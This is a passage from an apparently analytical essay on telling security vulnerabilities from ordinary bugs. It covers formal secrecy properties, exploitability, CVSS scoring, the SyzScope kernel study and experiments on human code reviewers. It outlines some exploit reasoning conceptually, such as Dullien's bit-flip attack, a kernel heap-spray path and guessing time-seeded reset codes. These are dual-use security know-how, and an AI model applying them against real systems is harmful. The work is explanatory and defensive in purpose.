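The timing flaw is harder to test for than the missing owner check. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain the difference using traces, where a trace is the sequence of states that a program goes through in one run. A trace property is a set *P* of permitted traces. If *T* is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies the property when

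*T* ⊆ *P*,

so it is possible to judge each run separately.

Access control is a safety property, a kind of trace property that forbids some bad event that later events cannot undo. In the web shop, the bad event is a customer reading an invoice without permission. One recorded run in which customer 17 reads customer 23's invoice is enough to prove that the shop breaks the rule. A tester who knows the rule can produce such a run in a minute with two test accounts. Similarly, one query in which an input acts as a command is enough to prove an injection flaw, but the tester must know which parts of the query came from the input. Ray and Ligatti found that detecting injection precisely requires watching the application from the inside while it runs.

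Secrecy rules often need more than one run. Goguen and Meseguer's definition concerns a machine that users operate by giving commands. Let *w* be a sequence of commands from all users, let *G* be a group of users, and let *P*_G(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from *G* deleted. Write ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ for what user *u* sees after the sequence *w*. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if, for every *w* and every *u* in *G*′,

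⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦*P*_G(*w*)⟧ᵤ.

Noninterference requires that certain users' actions have no effect on what certain other users see. If Ann must not interfere with Bob, and she creates a file before he lists the files he can see, his list must be the same as if she had done nothing. A tester can't check the rule from Bob's list alone and also needs the list he gets when Ann does nothing.

A closely related rule, observational determinism, suits the token better. It requires that two runs which start out differing only in secrets look the same to an outsider throughout. Suppose the attacker's guess starts with the byte 65. The function rejects the guess after one comparison if the real token starts with 66, but after at least two if the token starts with 65 and differs later. Both answers are correct and nothing bad happens in either run, so the leak appears only when someone compares how long the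 two runs take.

Clarkson and Schneider call a rule of this general form a hyperproperty. It is a set **H** of permitted systems, each represented by its whole set of traces, and a system satisfies it when

*T* ∈ **H**.

Hyperproperties can express every trace property. They can also express noninterference, which no trace property can, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which others the system can produce. Observational determinism belongs to a more manageable class, 2-safety, in which two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation. A tool can therefore treat two copies of the program as one larger program and check it with methods for single runs. This takes more work, but a programmer who already has the rule needs no new mathematics to check it.

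The theory also explains how an implementation can follow its specification and still leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an observer cannot infer the secret from the output. A version that always outputs the secret bit still does only what the description allows, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, a specification that requires only the right answer from a comparison allows any running time. The comparison may therefore stop early, which makes its running time depend on the token.

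Neither definition identifies what an outsider can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes everything the system shows its users, and they leave out anything users learn by other means. If the output is only "accepted" or "rejected", the model contains no timing leak to find. Strict noninterference would also forbid every login check, because the answer "rejected" reveals that the correct token is not the one the visitor sent. Before a tool can check anything, the programmer has to permit this small leak by deciding that outsiders may learn the answer but not how long it took.

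### Security bugs as extra behaviour

In *Testing for Software Security*, Thompson and Whittaker (2002) explain less formally why testers miss such flaws. They argue that an ordinary bug is usually wrong or missing behaviour, where the software should do A but does B, or should do A and B but does only A. A security bug tends to be extra behaviour, where the software does A as it should but also does B in the process. Their example is a media player that plays every file perfectly but writes an unencrypted copy to temporary storage, where a pirate can pick it up. Testers compare the output with the specification, find A and stop looking. In the summary of a talk with the same title, Thompson and Whittaker write, "Software can be correct without being secure." *Red-Team Application Security Testing*, a follow-up article in Dr. Dobb's Journal, describes a similar flaw in software for sending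 mail. Testers had probably sent messages thousands of times without noticing the unprotected copies.

The account fits the token comparison very well, because the function gives the right answer but also reveals how much of the guess was right. It fits SQL injection fairly well, because the login page accepts the right passwords but also runs a stranger's commands. However, the same defect stops a user named O'Brian from logging in, which is plainly wrong behaviour.

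The invoice page fits either description. Showing invoices to other people is extra behaviour if the specification is "customers can view their invoices", but a missing refusal if it is "refuse anyone who does not own the invoice". The code and the harm are the same in both cases, so whether the behaviour is extra or missing depends on how the specification is worded. One of Thompson and Whittaker's own cases has this difficulty, because the security failure was a block that didn't happen. Internet Explorer had a feature that blocked websites without a content rating, but if the browser failed to load one library file, users could visit any site.

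Thompson and Whittaker qualify their claims with "typically" and "tend to", so these cases do not refute them. Their account is more useful for finding flaws than for classifying them. Testers can use it to decide where to look, such as in temporary files, network traffic and error messages, but programs do many things that no specification mentions, and most are harmless. A temporary copy of a shopping list matters less than a temporary copy of a film whose owner sells it encrypted. The media player's flaw is a vulnerability only under a rule that protects the film's owner from the person using the player. Another of their examples is a login page that shows one message for an unknown user name and a different one for a wrong password. This helps forgetful users, but it also lets a stranger find out who has an account. That disclosure matters on a medical site, but hardly at all on a forum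 that shows user names beside every post.

### What a coder can work out without studying attacks

Ordinary programming texts cover most of the knowledge needed for the invoice and database examples. Web application tutorials cover accounts, owners and permissions, and database manuals explain how to keep values separate from commands. A coder may still forget to check who owns an invoice, but doesn't need to have read about attacks to see the problem when someone reports that changing a number in the address bar opens another customer's invoice.

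Timing leaks also support the view that security judgment depends on knowing past attacks. Every competent programmer knows that a loop takes longer if it runs more times. But a triager who has not heard of timing attacks might close a report that a comparison is a few nanoseconds slower for some inputs. The triager would also need to know that someone could measure such a difference across a network, which researchers learned by trying it.

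Weak randomness is similar, though a programmer can get further by reasoning. Suppose a site generates password-reset codes with a general-purpose random number generator whose starting value, or seed, is the current time in seconds. The codes look random and differ from one another, so tests pass. But the same seed always produces the same code. An attacker who requests a reset for somebody else's account knows the time to within a few seconds and may have only ten codes to try. Introductory courses explain seeds, usually as a way to repeat an experiment, and a programmer who remembers this can work out the attack after asking who else might know the time.

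Misuse of cryptography can be equally simple once someone has pointed it out. One way to encrypt a message *m* is to combine it with a secret sequence *k* using the same operator as in the repaired comparison, giving *m* ⊕ *k*. If a program uses *k* for two messages, both decrypt correctly, but an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions:

(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The secret cancels out, and anyone who knows one message can recover the other. A programmer can follow this with school algebra. The difficult part is thinking to try it, since the program only has to encrypt and decrypt.

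Keyczar and the OpenID software are evidence that people overlook such leaks, but weaker evidence that they would misjudge a leak once it was described to them. Keyczar's developers had studied cryptography and still missed the flaw, so a lack of security reading cannot be the whole explanation. Once a threat model includes the sentence "attackers can time our responses and repeat their guesses", a programmer can get the 4,096 by multiplication. Someone had to learn from attacks that the sentence was worth including, but later programmers need only read it. Programmers can now also come across the idea while looking up how to compare two strings, because PHP has included `hash_equals()`, a comparison designed to take the same time wherever the strings differ, since version 5.6 (Paragon Initiative Enterprises, 2015).

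To assess the invoice, a triager had to know what the shop promised its customers. To assess the query, the triager had to know how SQL separates values from commands. For the token, the triager had to know that a stranger can learn a secret from how long the program takes to give a correct answer, and could not get this fact from the program or its specification.

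## Judging whether a defect can be exploited

An attacker can exploit the web shop's invoice page by changing a number in the address bar, and a triager can check this in a minute. For memory errors, determining whether an attacker can exploit the defect is often the hardest step. A defect is exploitable if at least one sequence of inputs makes the program break a security rule, so one working exploit proves it. To show that a defect is not exploitable, a triager has to rule out every sequence an attacker could send, and a week of failed attempts rules out only the sequences they tried.

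*Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* points out that when a program that builds exploits automatically finds none, this shows only that the bug does not suit the program's method. When the program does find an exploit, the result applies only to the version and settings the exploit ran on. An exploit that works only with a product's defences switched off is weaker evidence about the product people use.

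Experts have often been wrong about which bugs attackers could use. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gives three examples: flaws in the mail program Sendmail, a copy with a negative length in the web server Apache, and random bit flips caused by faulty memory chips. In each case, much of the security community was convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with the corrupted memory, until somebody exploited it. The Apache case is a reason to be cautious about Lacombe and Bardin's weighted score, which is almost zero for enormous copies because they normally just crash the program.

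### Exploitation as programming

Dullien explains why people misjudge such bugs. He starts from the intended machine, the program the developer meant to write, described as a set of states and how inputs move it from one to another. The actual software simulates this machine on an ordinary processor. The contents of memory usually match an intended state or a temporary step between two intended states. Dullien calls any other contents a weird state.

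A program in a weird state usually keeps running. It applies its normal operations to memory contents they were not written to handle, and each new input triggers another operation. The attacker can therefore choose inputs much as a programmer chooses instructions. Dullien calls the resulting computer a weird machine, and an exploit is a program for it that violates a security property of the intended machine. Because nobody designed the weird machine, its limits are hard to determine.

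His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a nonzero 32-bit number. Anyone who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess, so after *n* requests the chance of having obtained another user's secret is at most

*n* / 2³².

Dullien lets the attacker pause the server once, at any moment, and flip one chosen bit of its memory, except in a few cells that represent the processor's registers.

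One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each entry takes up three cells: the password, the secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker first adds and removes pairs until one of their own entries lies directly before the victim's, and another entry contains its address, 6. Flipping the last bit of that address changes it to 7, so the server now reads the attacker's entry one cell too late:

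| Cell | Contents | How the server reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Not read |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Address of the next entry | Secret |
| 9 | Victim's password | Address of the next entry |
| 10 | Victim's secret | Not part of this entry |

The attacker sends the number in cell 7, a number they chose. The server accepts it as a password, prints the contents of cell 8 and deletes the "entry". Deleting an entry writes the address of the next free space, in this case 12, into the entry's third cell. Here that is cell 9, which holds the victim's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker then sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

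Another version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the start on every request. The array contains no addresses to corrupt, so a flipped bit can only alter a stored password or secret. Dullien shows that, for each of the five kinds of change one flip can make, an attacker who cannot flip bits could get the same output with at most 10,000 extra requests. The flip therefore gives an attacker no more advantage than 10,000 extra guesses at a number with 4,294,967,296 possible values.

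This proof needed a complete description of the intended machine, a security property stated as a probability, the exact program, and a precise limit on what the attacker can corrupt. It also needed a list of every state that one bit flip could lead to. An attacker with two flips would require a new proof. Nobody has such a description for a browser or an operating system kernel, so "not exploitable" usually means nobody has found a way to exploit the defect yet.

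Dullien goes further and says that, given enough time to prepare an exploit, bugs that can't be exploited are the exception. He presents this as common knowledge among exploit writers, and the two servers do not prove it. The claim is most convincing for bugs that let an attacker corrupt memory of their choosing, and less so for a null-pointer access at a fixed address, where the processor stops the program before it can do anything else.

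### How mitigations change the verdict

A mitigation is a defence that makes bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Suppose a missing length check in `print_label` lets an attacker overflow its buffer, and the attacker wants to replace the return address. A stack canary may stop the program before it uses the new address. Address randomisation places code and data at random locations, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. If the program runs in a sandbox, an attacker who takes it over still needs another bug to reach the rest of the machine.

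How much a mitigation helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what other bugs they can use. Suppose that to exploit an overflow, an attacker must guess which of 65,536 equally likely positions the code is at. A single guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding, which may be enough protection for a program that a person starts by hand. If a server restarts at a new position after every crash, an attacker who tries 65,536 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If another bug reveals where the code is, one attempt is enough. Under the Linux kernel's documentation, a leaked kernel address is not a vulnerability by itself, but such leaks should still be reported and fixed. A triager who judged the leak and the overflow separately could underrate both.

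Some mitigations block only one technique. Control-flow integrity, for instance, stops a program from jumping to unintended places in its code. Dullien's password attack makes no such jump, so even perfect control-flow integrity would not stop it. He prefers mitigations that detect corrupted memory and end the program, whatever the attacker is attempting. If a defence blocks only one technique, attackers may need to find a replacement only once and can then reuse it against the same target.

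A mitigation can justify a lower severity, but it seldom justifies calling a vulnerability an ordinary bug. An overflow that a stack canary catches still stops a server, and somebody else may compile the same code without the canary. Chrome's rule for use-after-free bugs covered by MiraclePtr is an exception, because Chromium's developers control both the code and the defence.

### What a CVSS score measures

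Most published severity scores, including the two that the NVD gave curl, use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose base score runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what rights it needs, whether a victim must act, whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed numerical value. When the damage stays within the component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

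Under the NVD's first, worst-case assumptions about the curl bug, the calculation is:

- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89
- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87
- Score: 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

Under its revised assumptions, with a local user and only a slight loss of availability, it is:

- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41
- Score: 3.25, rounded up to 3.3

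The "exploitability" part of a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) base score describes the conditions for an attack, as specified by the assessor. It does not measure whether anyone can build an exploit, how reliably one would work, or whether attackers are using one. CVSS has optional metrics for the state of known exploits and the importance of the affected system, but many published scores omit these. Someone who patches in order of base score is therefore ranking defects by how bad an attack would be under the assessor's assumptions, not by how likely it is.

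### How often a low-risk label is wrong

*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured how reliably the first error detected from a bug indicates the bug's danger. It studied Linux kernel bugs that the testing service syzbot had found and labelled by that error. The label can understate the danger because the fuzzer stops the kernel at the first error, which helps developers find the cause but hides what the kernel would have done next.

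In one case, Syzbot reported that the kernel had read past the end of an array (an out-of-bounds read) while deleting rules for network traffic. If the kernel carries on, it normally crashes soon afterwards because the value it read is not a valid address, so the bug looks minor. But an attacker can first fill the neighbouring memory with chosen data, so that the value is a valid address. The kernel then writes a zero there, and a few steps later it calls a function whose address the attacker supplied. Zou and colleagues wrote an exploit that took control of the kernel this way. The kernel's developers had taken almost four months to fix the bug, and nobody had requested a CVE number.

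The researchers called a bug high-risk if it let the kernel write to memory it should not, call a function through a corrupted pointer, or release memory wrongly. Everything else was low-risk, including reads outside an object and failed internal checks. They collected 1,170 bugs that syzbot's reports made look low-risk and that came with a program to trigger them. Their tool, SyzScope, then searched for worse effects in three steps:

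1. It fuzzed variations of the triggering program for up to three hours, letting the kernel continue past the first error. It did this only for fixed bugs, since it needed the repair to check that a new effect came from the same bug.
2. It analysed the source code to find dangerous operations that used the affected memory.
3. It used symbolic execution for up to four hours to check whether the kernel could reach those operations if an attacker controlled that memory.

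| First report | Bugs examined | Found high-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read outside an object or after its release | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Warning, failed check or invalid pointer | 883 | 46 | 5% |
| All | 1,170 | 183 | 16% |

Of the 183 high-risk bugs, 173 allowed a wrong write and 42 allowed a call through a corrupted pointer. To exploit one, an attacker would still have to arrange the kernel's memory reliably and get past its mitigations, which SyzScope does not attempt. The researchers examined a few of the most dangerous cases by hand and built three programs that hijacked the kernel. The search had time limits, so some of the remaining 987 bugs may also be dangerous. The 16% is an error rate for automatic labels and is weak evidence of how often an experienced kernel developer would be wrong.

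The labels still affect how quickly developers fix bugs and how quickly those fixes are adopted. According to Zou and colleagues, developers took an average of 29 days to fix out-of-bounds writes and 89 days to fix out-of-bounds reads. Linux distributions and phone makers must then add each fix from the main kernel to the versions they maintain. For Ubuntu 18.04, this took an average of 59 days for out-of-bounds writes and 83 days for warnings.

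The researchers' best-known example of late recognition is CVE-2019-2215, a use-after-free that could give an attacker full control of most Android phones. Syzbot reported it and the kernel's developers fixed it in 52 days, but the fix took more than a year to reach Android's kernels because nobody had recognised the bug's importance. Google learned how serious the bug was after catching attackers using it. A CVE number can get fixes adopted sooner. When Zou and colleagues obtained CVE-2021-33034 for one of their high-risk bugs, Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat and Debian acted on it immediately. They had requested CVE numbers for 32 bugs that developers had already fixed, and had received eight by the time they published.

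These cases show that vulnerabilities are sometimes recognized late and that the delay can do harm, but they don't show how often this happens. An earlier tool that searched 54,000 kernel changes for security fixes identified 227. Zou and colleagues consider that count incomplete because the tool examined only the changes and did not trigger the bugs.

### Whether security bugs deserve separate treatment

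Since first judgements are unreliable, some developers argue against sorting bugs this way. In November 2017 Linus Torvalds told a developer who worked on kernel defences to repeat the mantra "security problems are just bugs". Elsewhere in the exchange he was a little more careful and called them "primarily" just bugs, as quoted in Errata Security's *Why Linus is right (as usual)* (2017).

Torvalds (2017), in *Re*, wrote that security people may consider the work done once the kernel stops a bad memory access. For a developer, the access is only a symptom, and somebody still has to find and repair the cause. For a user, the access was almost never an attack, and the new defence has killed a program that had always worked. He therefore wanted new defences to begin by only reporting what they find, and to start killing programs after ordinary users had run the defences for months without trouble.

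Donenfeld (2017), in *Re*, had agreed that the security industry was obsessed with individual bugs. But because programmers will keep making mistakes, he wanted defences that make whole classes of bugs harmless, including bugs nobody has found. If those defences worked perfectly, he wrote, Torvalds's mantra would be "even more true". Torvalds accepted the aim of limiting the damage, but they disagreed about how much disruption users should put up with in the process.

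The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, have followed the same principle since 1996. Their security page describes a team of six to twelve auditors who read every critical component file by file, looking for basic software bugs. They fix what they find without first proving that anyone could exploit it, which can take far longer than the fix. Months later, they have sometimes learned that a bug they had already fixed was exploitable. In other cases, they had fixed a bug that a complicated attack relied on, which protected the system from that attack.

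The harm falls on people who run older versions. OpenBSD's developers say they lack the time to package every small fix for their existing releases, so the current source code usually contains minor security fixes that the last release does not. They say the missing fixes have minimal impact and unproven exploitability, but also that many simple bugs turn out to have security consequences they could not predict. grsecurity, which sells a hardened version of Linux and has long criticised Torvalds's approach, makes a similar complaint about "bugs are bugs", arguing that if nobody marks the security fixes, the only way to have them all is to run the latest kernel. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the delay in fixing Android phones supports its point.

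Developers need to rank bugs because they can't fix them as fast as new ones are found. In June 2021, syzbot took less than 0.4 days to report a new kernel bug, while developers took 51 days on average to fix one. Some bugs will have to wait, and without a ranking, which ones wait depends on chance or convenience. Administrators with thousands of machines face the same problem with patches, because each update needs testing and may break something. Attackers are known to have used only a small minority of published vulnerabilities, so patching every one with equal urgency takes effort away from the dangerous ones.

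The ranker's mistakes are harder to see, because a bug ranked low looks safe and may go unexamined until an attacker finds it. Still, the SyzScope results favour ranking if people treat a low rank as provisional. Invalid reads made up a quarter of the supposedly low-risk bugs (287 of 1,170) but three-quarters of those that turned out to be high-risk, so someone with time to re-examine only some of the bugs would have done well to start there. Torvalds and the OpenBSD auditors are right that people can fix a bug without first proving it can be exploited, but a rough ranking helps anyone with a backlog decide which bugs to fix first.

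### Broad CVE numbers and a narrow private list

The Linux kernel's developers now label many bugs as potential security issues but handle few of them in secret. The kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that the team assigning CVE numbers is cautious and gives one to any bug fix it identifies as a potential security issue. It does so because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. The team cannot know which parts of the kernel people run, so it leaves them to decide which entries matter to them. Many entries will not concern most users. The documentation recommends installing all released changes together instead of selecting individual fixes.

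Linux kernel documentation reserves the private security list for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, threaten many users and give an attacker a capability they should not have on a correctly configured system.

The two policies can coexist because they apply at different times and their mistakes have different consequences. The team normally waits until a fix is in a stable kernel before it assigns a CVE number automatically. An unnecessary number gives administrators more to read, while a missing one may leave phones unpatched for a year. A private report concerns a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Each unnecessary report takes time from a small group, and Tarreau notes that closed discussions tend to produce worse fixes, because fewer people can test them or point out that they break a legitimate use.

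A bug can therefore receive a CVE number without having been reported to the private list, as with the AI-found bugs that the developers treat as public. Under Tarreau's proposal, whoever finds such a bug writes to the maintainers and a public list but leaves the program that triggers it out of the public message. The bug can get its CVE number after it is fixed. Assigning CVE numbers so generously leaves the ranking of bugs to the kernel's users instead of its developers. Users know their own systems but usually know much less about the kernel. An administrator who has to patch by CVE number gets little more help from a list that includes nearly every bug than from no list.

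Judging exploitability took more security-specific knowledge than the earlier steps. Dullien's proof for the array server used only the program, a stated rule and a limit on the attacker, and SyzScope's search needed no records of past attacks. But Zou and colleagues based their definition of high risk on exploit research and on bugs attackers had used. They also had to know that an attacker can fill freed or neighbouring memory with chosen data. Without that knowledge, the out-of-bounds read looks like a simple crash. Dullien says that people who write exploits rarely record such knowledge precisely, so some of it may be missing even from an unfiltered corpus.

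## How well human developers tell vulnerabilities from bugs

Programmers can read code, but many have read little about attacks, so studies of them roughly test whether coding skill is enough to recognise a vulnerability. A developer may miss one because they do not understand what the code does or do not know the rule or fact that makes it dangerous. They may also miss it because they are not looking for security problems, even if they have the knowledge to recognise it.

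### Two flaws in a holiday system

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people review about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' holidays in an online experiment. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code contained one vulnerability and one ordinary bug, a mistake in handling a rare case. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the study was about security.

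The vulnerability was an SQL injection for 80 of the participants and a missing range check on a number for the other 66. Without the check, someone could benefit by sending a negative number. For example, if a program subtracts the days an employee requests from their allowance, a request for −5 days adds five days to it.

The SQL injection was much easier to find than the unchecked number. 52 of 80 people found the injection, while only 14 of 66 found the unchecked number. The two groups did about equally well on the ordinary bug (39 and 37 people found it), so the difference was probably not due to skill or effort. People who found the ordinary bug were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. A single bug is a crude measure of coding ability, but this result doesn't support the idea that people use the same skill to find bugs and vulnerabilities.

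Both flaws come from failing to check input, but SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in a well-known web comic. People who found the SQL injection mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who found the unchecked number usually credited a habit of checking inputs. So reading about an attack or suffering one seems to help people notice the same flaw later. But the comparison covers only two flaws, and they may differ in other ways, such as how much they stand out in the code.

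Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found that. The other 45 may not have thought of sending a negative number. A failure to think about security cannot explain their result, because they knew that a vulnerability was somewhere in the 145 lines of code. A lack of specialist knowledge is also a poor explanation, since any programmer can subtract a negative number and any employee knows that staff may not award themselves extra leave.

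Some participants found a defect but were wrong or unsure about which kind it was. Eight said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Three who reported the SQL injection only on the second look said they had noticed it the first time but had not been confident that it was a problem.

### What a reminder about security changes

A warning that a vulnerability exists is a strong hint, and the participants in that experiment also got a second look at the code. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects by giving different people different instructions. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. A control group of 33 received no special instructions. Another 41 learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other 76 received the same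 instructions and a security checklist.

This code contained two vulnerabilities. If a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also stored passwords using MD5, an old algorithm that turns a password into a code meant to be hard to reverse. MD5 is so fast that an attacker who steals the codes can test huge numbers of guesses against them.

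| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in the log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the 2021 rows, the last column adds the people who succeeded on the second look. In the 2022 rows, it shows a separate group who received the instruction but no checklist.

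The researchers report that people who received any of the security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the number who succeeded divided by the number who failed. In the control group, 8 people found at least one of the two flaws and 25 found neither. Among everyone else, 84 found at least one and 33 found neither. This gives

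(84 ÷ 33) ÷ (8 ÷ 25) ≈ 8.

The share of people who found something rose from 24% to 72%, which is a threefold increase.

The one-sentence instruction about security raised the detection rate for each flaw by about 40 percentage points. It can't have taught anyone how MD5 works, so many people in the control group probably had the knowledge and were not using it. Braz and colleagues describe a similar finding by Naiakshina and colleagues, who asked 40 computer science students to write code that stored passwords. None of the students whose task did not mention security stored the passwords securely, but 12 of the 20 told to write a secure solution took some security measures.

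Even with the instruction, 39% of reviewers missed MD5 and 54% missed the password in the log. The most common explanation for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge or experience. For the log, more people said they had overlooked the code. Participants gave these explanations after the researchers had shown them the answer, so hindsight may have influenced them, but the explanations fit the flaws. A reviewer has to know that MD5 is weak to see the problem, while anyone who notices that the log contains passwords can see why that is bad. The only person in the control group who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging sensitive data.

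The checklists made no significant difference. One had 22 questions and the other had seven chosen to suit this code, and both included questions related to the two flaws. Of the 41 people with the shorter list, 19 found the password in the log, the same number as in the group without a checklist. The reviewers' main problem was therefore probably not the lack of a list of rules. A checklist can only remind a reviewer to look at the choice of algorithm, and one participant who had a checklist still thought that MD5 was a good choice.

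Reviewers seem to need reminding about security in their daily work too. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on software where security matters. Only 9 mentioned security when asked what they focus on during code review, but after the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. Records of real reviews also suggest that security gets little attention. According to Braz and colleagues' 2021 paper, di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium project concerned possible security flaws. A HackerNoon summary of this research reports that a 2023 study of packages for NodeJS, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, also found that reviewers identified few security problems, although they did catch some well-known kinds.

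### Whether experience helps

In both experiments, years of professional experience did not significantly predict who found a vulnerability after the researchers controlled for other differences between participants. In 2021, however, participants were more likely to succeed if they reviewed code often or said that they thought about vulnerabilities while writing it. The second habit also predicted who found the password in the log in 2022. With about 150 participants each, the experiments could have missed a modest effect of experience, and a long career doesn't guarantee skill. Still, the results are evidence against the view that people become good at spotting vulnerabilities just by gaining programming experience.

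Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, asked developers to find vulnerabilities planted in Anchor CMS, a web application for publishing articles. Braz and colleagues describe the reviewers' success as fairly low, and note Edmundson's concern that several people may have to inspect the same code before one of them finds a flaw. Because the reviewers knew to look for vulnerabilities, a failure to think about security cannot explain this result. They may have lacked knowledge of attacks or misread the code, but the number of flaws they found isn't enough to tell which.

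In 2018, Votipka and colleagues interviewed software testers, who examine programs before release, and hackers, who examine them afterwards. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, which builds on their work, reports that they derived a common process for both groups. The groups differed mainly in the experience they brought to it. This suggests that knowledge of earlier flaws matters more than any special method, although interviews only show how people describe their work and don't measure how accurately they judge a bug. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, adds that companies have access to only a limited number of qualified experts, which suggests that not every good programmer can do the job.

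### Vulnerabilities filed as ordinary bugs

In all these experiments, people had to find a flaw before they could classify it. Bug trackers offer a more direct test, because whoever files a report has already noticed that something is wrong. Engineers at Cisco, the network equipment maker, marked each report as security-related or not. For *Identifying Security Fault Reports via Text Mining* (2009), Gegick, Rotella and Xie gave Cisco's security team a random sample of the reports that engineers had marked as not security-related. At least two members read each report independently and then settled any disagreements.

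Some of the reports did describe vulnerabilities. Cisco kept the number confidential, so the study shows that engineers mislabel such reports but not how often. Gegick, Rotella and Xie (2010) write in their paper's summary that people "often mislabel" these reports, partly because they lack security knowledge. The study's best-known figure, 78%, is the share of the mislabelled reports that the researchers' own program found, though it is easy to mistake for the rate of mislabelling.

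*Which Faults are Security Faults?* (Gegick, Xie and colleagues, 2009) gives an example much like O'Brian's failed login. A tester types "O'Neill" into a form, gets a database error and reports it as an ordinary bug, unaware that it may be a sign of a SQL injection vulnerability. The label can also affect the repair. An engineer who sees only a problem with apostrophes may filter them out, but an attacker can often get round the filter. A security engineer would use prepared statements, which keep the user's text separate from the command, and would limit the permissions of the application's database account.

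The reports often contain enough information to raise suspicion. In another of Gegick's examples, a user writes that the system crashes when it receives "excessive input" in the username field. Someone who knows about buffer overflows would want to look at that report, although it does not mention an attacker. The researchers gave their program a list of telling words they had chosen and retrained it on the security team's verdicts. It used only the words in each report, not the code or any knowledge of programs. After the retraining, the top tenth of its ranked list contained seven times as many mislabelled reports as a random tenth would, or 70% of all those in the test sample. Others have since given the task to language models, as in *Security Bug Report Prediction Within and Across Projects* (2025).

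Gegick's engineers had noticed the failure, so they didn't mislabel it because they had overlooked the defect. But the security team knew more about attacks than they did, and the researchers had asked the team to look for security problems. The 2022 code-review experiment suggests that some of the engineers would probably have corrected their own labels if someone had asked them to check again. Nobody reports having tried this at Cisco, so the lack of security knowledge that the researchers blame is only one possible cause of the mislabeling.

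A wrong label can expose users as well as delay the repair. *Better Security Bug Report Classification* (2019) notes that projects often publish vulnerability reports because someone has marked them as ordinary bugs. Wijayasekara uses the term "hidden impact bugs" for vulnerabilities that people recognise only after the bug is public. Before they do, an attacker who understands the report better than its author can use it to exploit the flaw.

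### Whether buggy code is also vulnerable code

If vulnerabilities are mostly ordinary programming mistakes with worse consequences, they should turn up where other bugs do. Gegick and colleagues had earlier built a statistical model to predict which components of a Cisco system were "attack-prone", meaning they had at least one known security report. The model used each component's size, how much of its code had changed, the number of warnings from automatic checking tools, and the number of faults people had found by inspection. Although none of these is specific to security, the model identified 76% of the attack-prone components.

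The researchers also report that 77% of the security reports their text program found belonged to components that this model had predicted to be attack-prone. Much of this agreement between the two methods comes from how they chose the sample. They drew equal numbers of reports from three groups of components: those the model had correctly flagged as attack-prone, those it had wrongly flagged, and those it had correctly left unflagged. Two-thirds of the reports therefore came from flagged components, so about 67% of the reports a program chose at random would have come from them too.

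The 76% is better evidence that bugs and vulnerabilities tend to occur together, though larger components have more of both, and engineers may have found more vulnerabilities where they looked harder. Even a perfect match would only help a triager decide where to look. If a component has 200 bugs and three of them are vulnerabilities, a triager who knows the component is risky still can't tell from that which three they are.

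### How far the results apply to language models

People miss some vulnerabilities because of limits on attention that a model may not share. In the 2022 experiment, people were more likely to find the password in the log if they spent longer on the review, and less likely if they had been interrupted for longer. A tester can ask a model to check every function for security problems and repeat the request as often as necessary. Since a single sentence made such a difference to people, a fair test of a model should also say that security matters. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the prompt didn't mention security.

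The results about knowledge are harder to transfer to models. Participants in these studies varied in how much they knew about security, but no study tested a group of good programmers who had never heard of SQL injection. A model trained without security writing could be close to such a programmer. Forty-five participants never found the unchecked number, which suggests that ordinary coding knowledge does not reliably lead people to think of an attack. A model might do better because it can try a negative value for every number in the program, a task that people would find tedious.

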